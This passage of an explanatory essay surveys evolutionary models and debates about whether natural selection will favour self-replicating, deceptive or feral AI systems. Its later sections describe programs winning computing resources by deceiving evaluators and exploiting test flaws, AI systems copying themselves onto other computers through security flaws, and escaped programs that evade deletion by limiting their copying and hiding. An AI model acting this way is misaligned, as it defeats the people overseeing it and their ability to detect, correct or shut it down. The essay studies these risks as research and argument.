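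But selection still removes consumption. If a machine produces 2 units of output and spends 0.25 on upkeep and 0.5 on making half a copy, its numbers hold steady and 1.25 units are left for people. A mutant that makes 0.6 copies and leaves 1.15 units has a growth factor of 1.1, so it spreads. With the same supply of electricity as before, and buyers who cannot tell the machines apart, the economy ends with about 433 machines. Each produces 0.75 units and spends a third on upkeep and two thirds on copies, leaving nothing for people. A machine that spent nothing on upkeep would die out, because it would make only 0.75 copies of itself under these conditions.

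Durability thus changes the division between upkeep and copying, but it does not protect consumption. Selection favors growth-maximizing reinvestment with zero consumption over full expansion. Durable machines would also give buyers more chances to observe each one, which would make the signals more accurate and slow the mutants down. But in the model, stopping every mutant would still require both perfect accuracy and prices that discourage firms from running mutants.

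Consumption disappears because making goods for people does not help the machine that makes them. But when buyers understand the software and prices penalize excess copying, only machines that also serve people get electricity. A machine's lineage then obtains resources partly by making goods for people, so for the lineage those goods are not consumption as defined earlier. The prediction of zero consumption therefore depends on useful machines going unrewarded, which competition alone does not guarantee.

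### Programs that design their successors

Ely and Szentes assume that machines make near-exact copies of themselves, but an AI system that designs its successors might produce programs very unlike itself. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) represents the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree, in which each program designs new ones and no program appears twice. A program's fitness in the model is the amount of computing power people choose to give its successors.

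Immediate fitness does not determine which program succeeds in the long run. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 and its descendants each have 1.1, while another has a fitness of 1 and its descendants each have 1.5. The first program has more descendants for four generations, but the second has more from the fifth generation on.

Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a program's descendants its lineage exponent. In the example, the two exponents are 1.1 and 1.5. A lineage exponent is the geometric mean, over many generations, of the ordinary average fitness among the descendants in each generation. Frank's account of bet-hedging combines the effects of luck in much the same way, averaging over relatives alive at the same time and multiplying across generations.

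Like a lineage exponent, the growth factor λ in the Euler–Lotka equation is a long-run rate of multiplication. Biologists can calculate λ from one life table because offspring inherit roughly the same table as their parents. But a lineage exponent depends on every program that the descendants will ever design, so nobody can measure it by observing the first program. The exponent may not exist at all, since the geometric mean of fitness never converges if, for example, fitness alternates between 1 and 2 in periods that lengthen fast enough.

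Harris's results depend on how reliably programs preserve what their ancestors achieved. In the table, η is a fixed probability above zero.

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| No further assumption | Fitness can fall, even to zero |
| Preservation: every program has at least a chance η of designing a successor as fit as itself | The long-run geometric mean of average fitness is at least η times the highest fitness within reach, but average fitness may keep fluctuating |
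| Locking, with an upper limit on fitness | Average fitness approaches the highest value within reach, and so does the fitness of nearly all programs |
| Locking, with no upper limit on fitness | Average fitness repeatedly reaches new heights, but a large share of programs may still have a fitness of zero |

Fitness can fall if each program designs only one successor and that successor is worse than the program itself, because selection then has no better alternative to favour. Biological mutation can also keep a population away from the highest fitness. For organisms with two traits, Harris's formula implies that a type with a peak fitness of 2 has a growth factor of only about 0.76, so it shrinks, if a typical mutation is as large as the width of the peak. A type with a peak fitness of 1.5 and a peak about three times as wide has a growth factor of about 1.09, because its mutated offspring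 lose less fitness. Experiments on viruses have confirmed that the type with the flatter peak can win.

Locking means that every program has a probability of at least η of producing a copy of itself that will only make identical copies. Whenever a better program appears, some of its successors are locked copies, which keep multiplying at its level of fitness. If fitness has an upper limit, the best of these lines outgrow everything else, and locked copies eventually make up almost the entire population. Without a limit, each new program may be so much fitter than all earlier ones that its own failed successors make up most of the next generation.

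As in Ely and Szentes's model, each program exists for only one generation, so it cannot survive alongside its successors. But a locked copy has the same effect as a surviving parent. In Cole's comparison of annuals and perennials, a parent that lives another year is equivalent to exactly one surviving offspring, and here the exact copy is that offspring. Locking therefore resembles maintenance, because it commits a share of each program's successors to keeping what the lineage already has. Harris assumes this share rather than calculating which value would make a lineage grow fastest.

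The model predicts that selection will approach the highest possible fitness only if there is locking and fitness has a limit. Even then, it does not predict how programs will divide their resources. People define fitness by deciding which programs get computing power, so if they reward good customer service, the programs that provide it will win. Harris also leaves out communication between AI systems, strategic behaviour and the merging of code from different lineages. In the model, a program's fitness never depends on which other programs are running, so crowding cannot change the outcome as it does for guppies or fruit flies.

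### Lineages that choose how many copies to run

Neither of these models lets an agent decide how many copies of itself to make. *The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) calls agents that make this decision "strategic replicators". Each is a lasting lineage with goals and a budget, and it starts and stops individual copies to suit its plans. The copies are temporary workers, so the lineage can lose many of them without harm.

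Vallier's theory assumes that lineages compete for limited resources, choose the mix of copies that best serves their goals, and rarely produce new types. It also assumes that resources move toward lineages that earn a higher return per unit of computing capacity. Mean performance then changes at a rate equal to the variance in performance between lineages, plus a term for how the lineages' changing shares affect performance. If the variance is 0.04 and the second term is −0.02, mean performance rises by 0.02 per unit of time. Mean performance never falls if, as Vallier requires, the second term is always smaller in size than the variance.

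The condition excludes many cases that matter in life-history theory, where crowding can reverse which type wins. The theory also assumes selection for return on compute, so it can't show that competition produces such selection. A lineage's return on compute also doesn't measure how much of that return it reinvests. Suppose two lineages earn the same return, but one pays half of it to its owners. The two do equally well if resources follow return on compute, as Vallier assumes. But the lineage that kept its whole return would grow faster if each had to fund its own growth.

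### Do AI systems face natural selection?

All three models assume that selection acts on AI systems over many generations. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that it will. He thinks AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. He expects competition to push companies and governments to give AI systems more autonomy and to adopt whichever work best. He thinks the most effective systems will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking, because evolution usually favours selfish behaviour.

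Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that they must therefore be selfish. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they leave, yet breeders have made many breeds gentle and obedient by controlling which dogs reproduce. Boudry and Friederich call AI systems domesticated in the same sense, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. Domesticated systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them for their ability to kill, just as some breeders have selected dogs for aggression.

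Boudry and Friederich also argue that market competition need not favour dangerous designs. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish airlines for accidents. They acknowledge that engineers understand aircraft far better than they understand today's AI systems, but reply that farmers bred crops and animals for thousands of years without knowing what genes were. The farmers sometimes got results they did not want, such as poisonous potatoes, but they still chose which plants to grow again.

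Ely and Szentes's model shows how this kind of control could fail. People in the model choose which machines get electricity, so the machines are domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, but buyers cannot see small differences between them. Harris describes a related problem that arises if people allocate computing power according to how useful a program seems and the program can raise its score by deceiving them. A program that earns 0.9 for real ability and 0.6 for deception beats an honest one that earns 1 for ability. If ability and deception add up in this way and programs inherit them independently, locking with limited fitness drives both to their highest values. Automatic tests could remove the advantage of deceiving people, though programs might still exploit flaws in the tests.

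Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human control. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without such control. They think current trends in AI may soon produce systems that can evolve. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend that people keep absolute, centralized control over AI systems' reproduction.

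They argue that breeding AI systems differs from breeding animals because developers select for cognitive ability, which may let a system escape control, whereas farmers select for traits such as milk yield, which have little effect on whether they can control a cow. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves in a game, so this example is weak evidence about systems that can write software and use other computers.

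Müller and colleagues also note that when a developer publishes a model for anyone to copy and change, many users select among the variants, and some want traits that the developer tried to remove. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of farmers and dog owners who produced different breeds without a central plan. If users want different things, selection is less likely to favour a single type of system everywhere. This is a reply to the claim that selection is blind, but malicious users could still breed dangerous systems deliberately.

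They disagree most about how near the ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents modify themselves and the modified versions compete. Boudry notes that people set the coding tests that determine which agents produce successors, so the process is still a form of breeding. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite recent work in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others copied themselves onto new computers by exploiting security flaws. They accept that this is not yet evolution. Copying leads to evolution only if the copies vary in heritable ways that affect how well they spread, and this continues for many generations.

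Müller and colleagues add that breeders can test only how a complex system behaves, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Harris's mathematics supports the concern that good average results may not be enough, because even when nearly all programs approach the highest fitness, a shrinking share may still fall far short of it, and a single program could be enough to cause a disaster. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators measure whether a deployed system can evolve, since the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem is hard to apply without measurable thresholds.

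If people keep control, which traits spread will depend on what they reward and how well they can detect it. If AI systems escape human control, life-history theory still gives no reason to expect the program that copies itself fastest to spread the most. Suppose a program makes one copy of itself a day, and defenders have a 10 percent chance each day of finding it and deleting it along with its new copy. Its daily growth factor is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. A program that makes three copies a day attracts more attention and has a 70 percent chance of being deleted along with all its new copies, so its growth factor is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2.

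The program that copies itself more slowly wins, and it could do even better by using some of its computing power to hide. Müller and colleagues expect attempts to delete such programs to favour the ones best at avoiding deletion, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry thinks AI systems will probably go feral at some point, but he expects a contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently.
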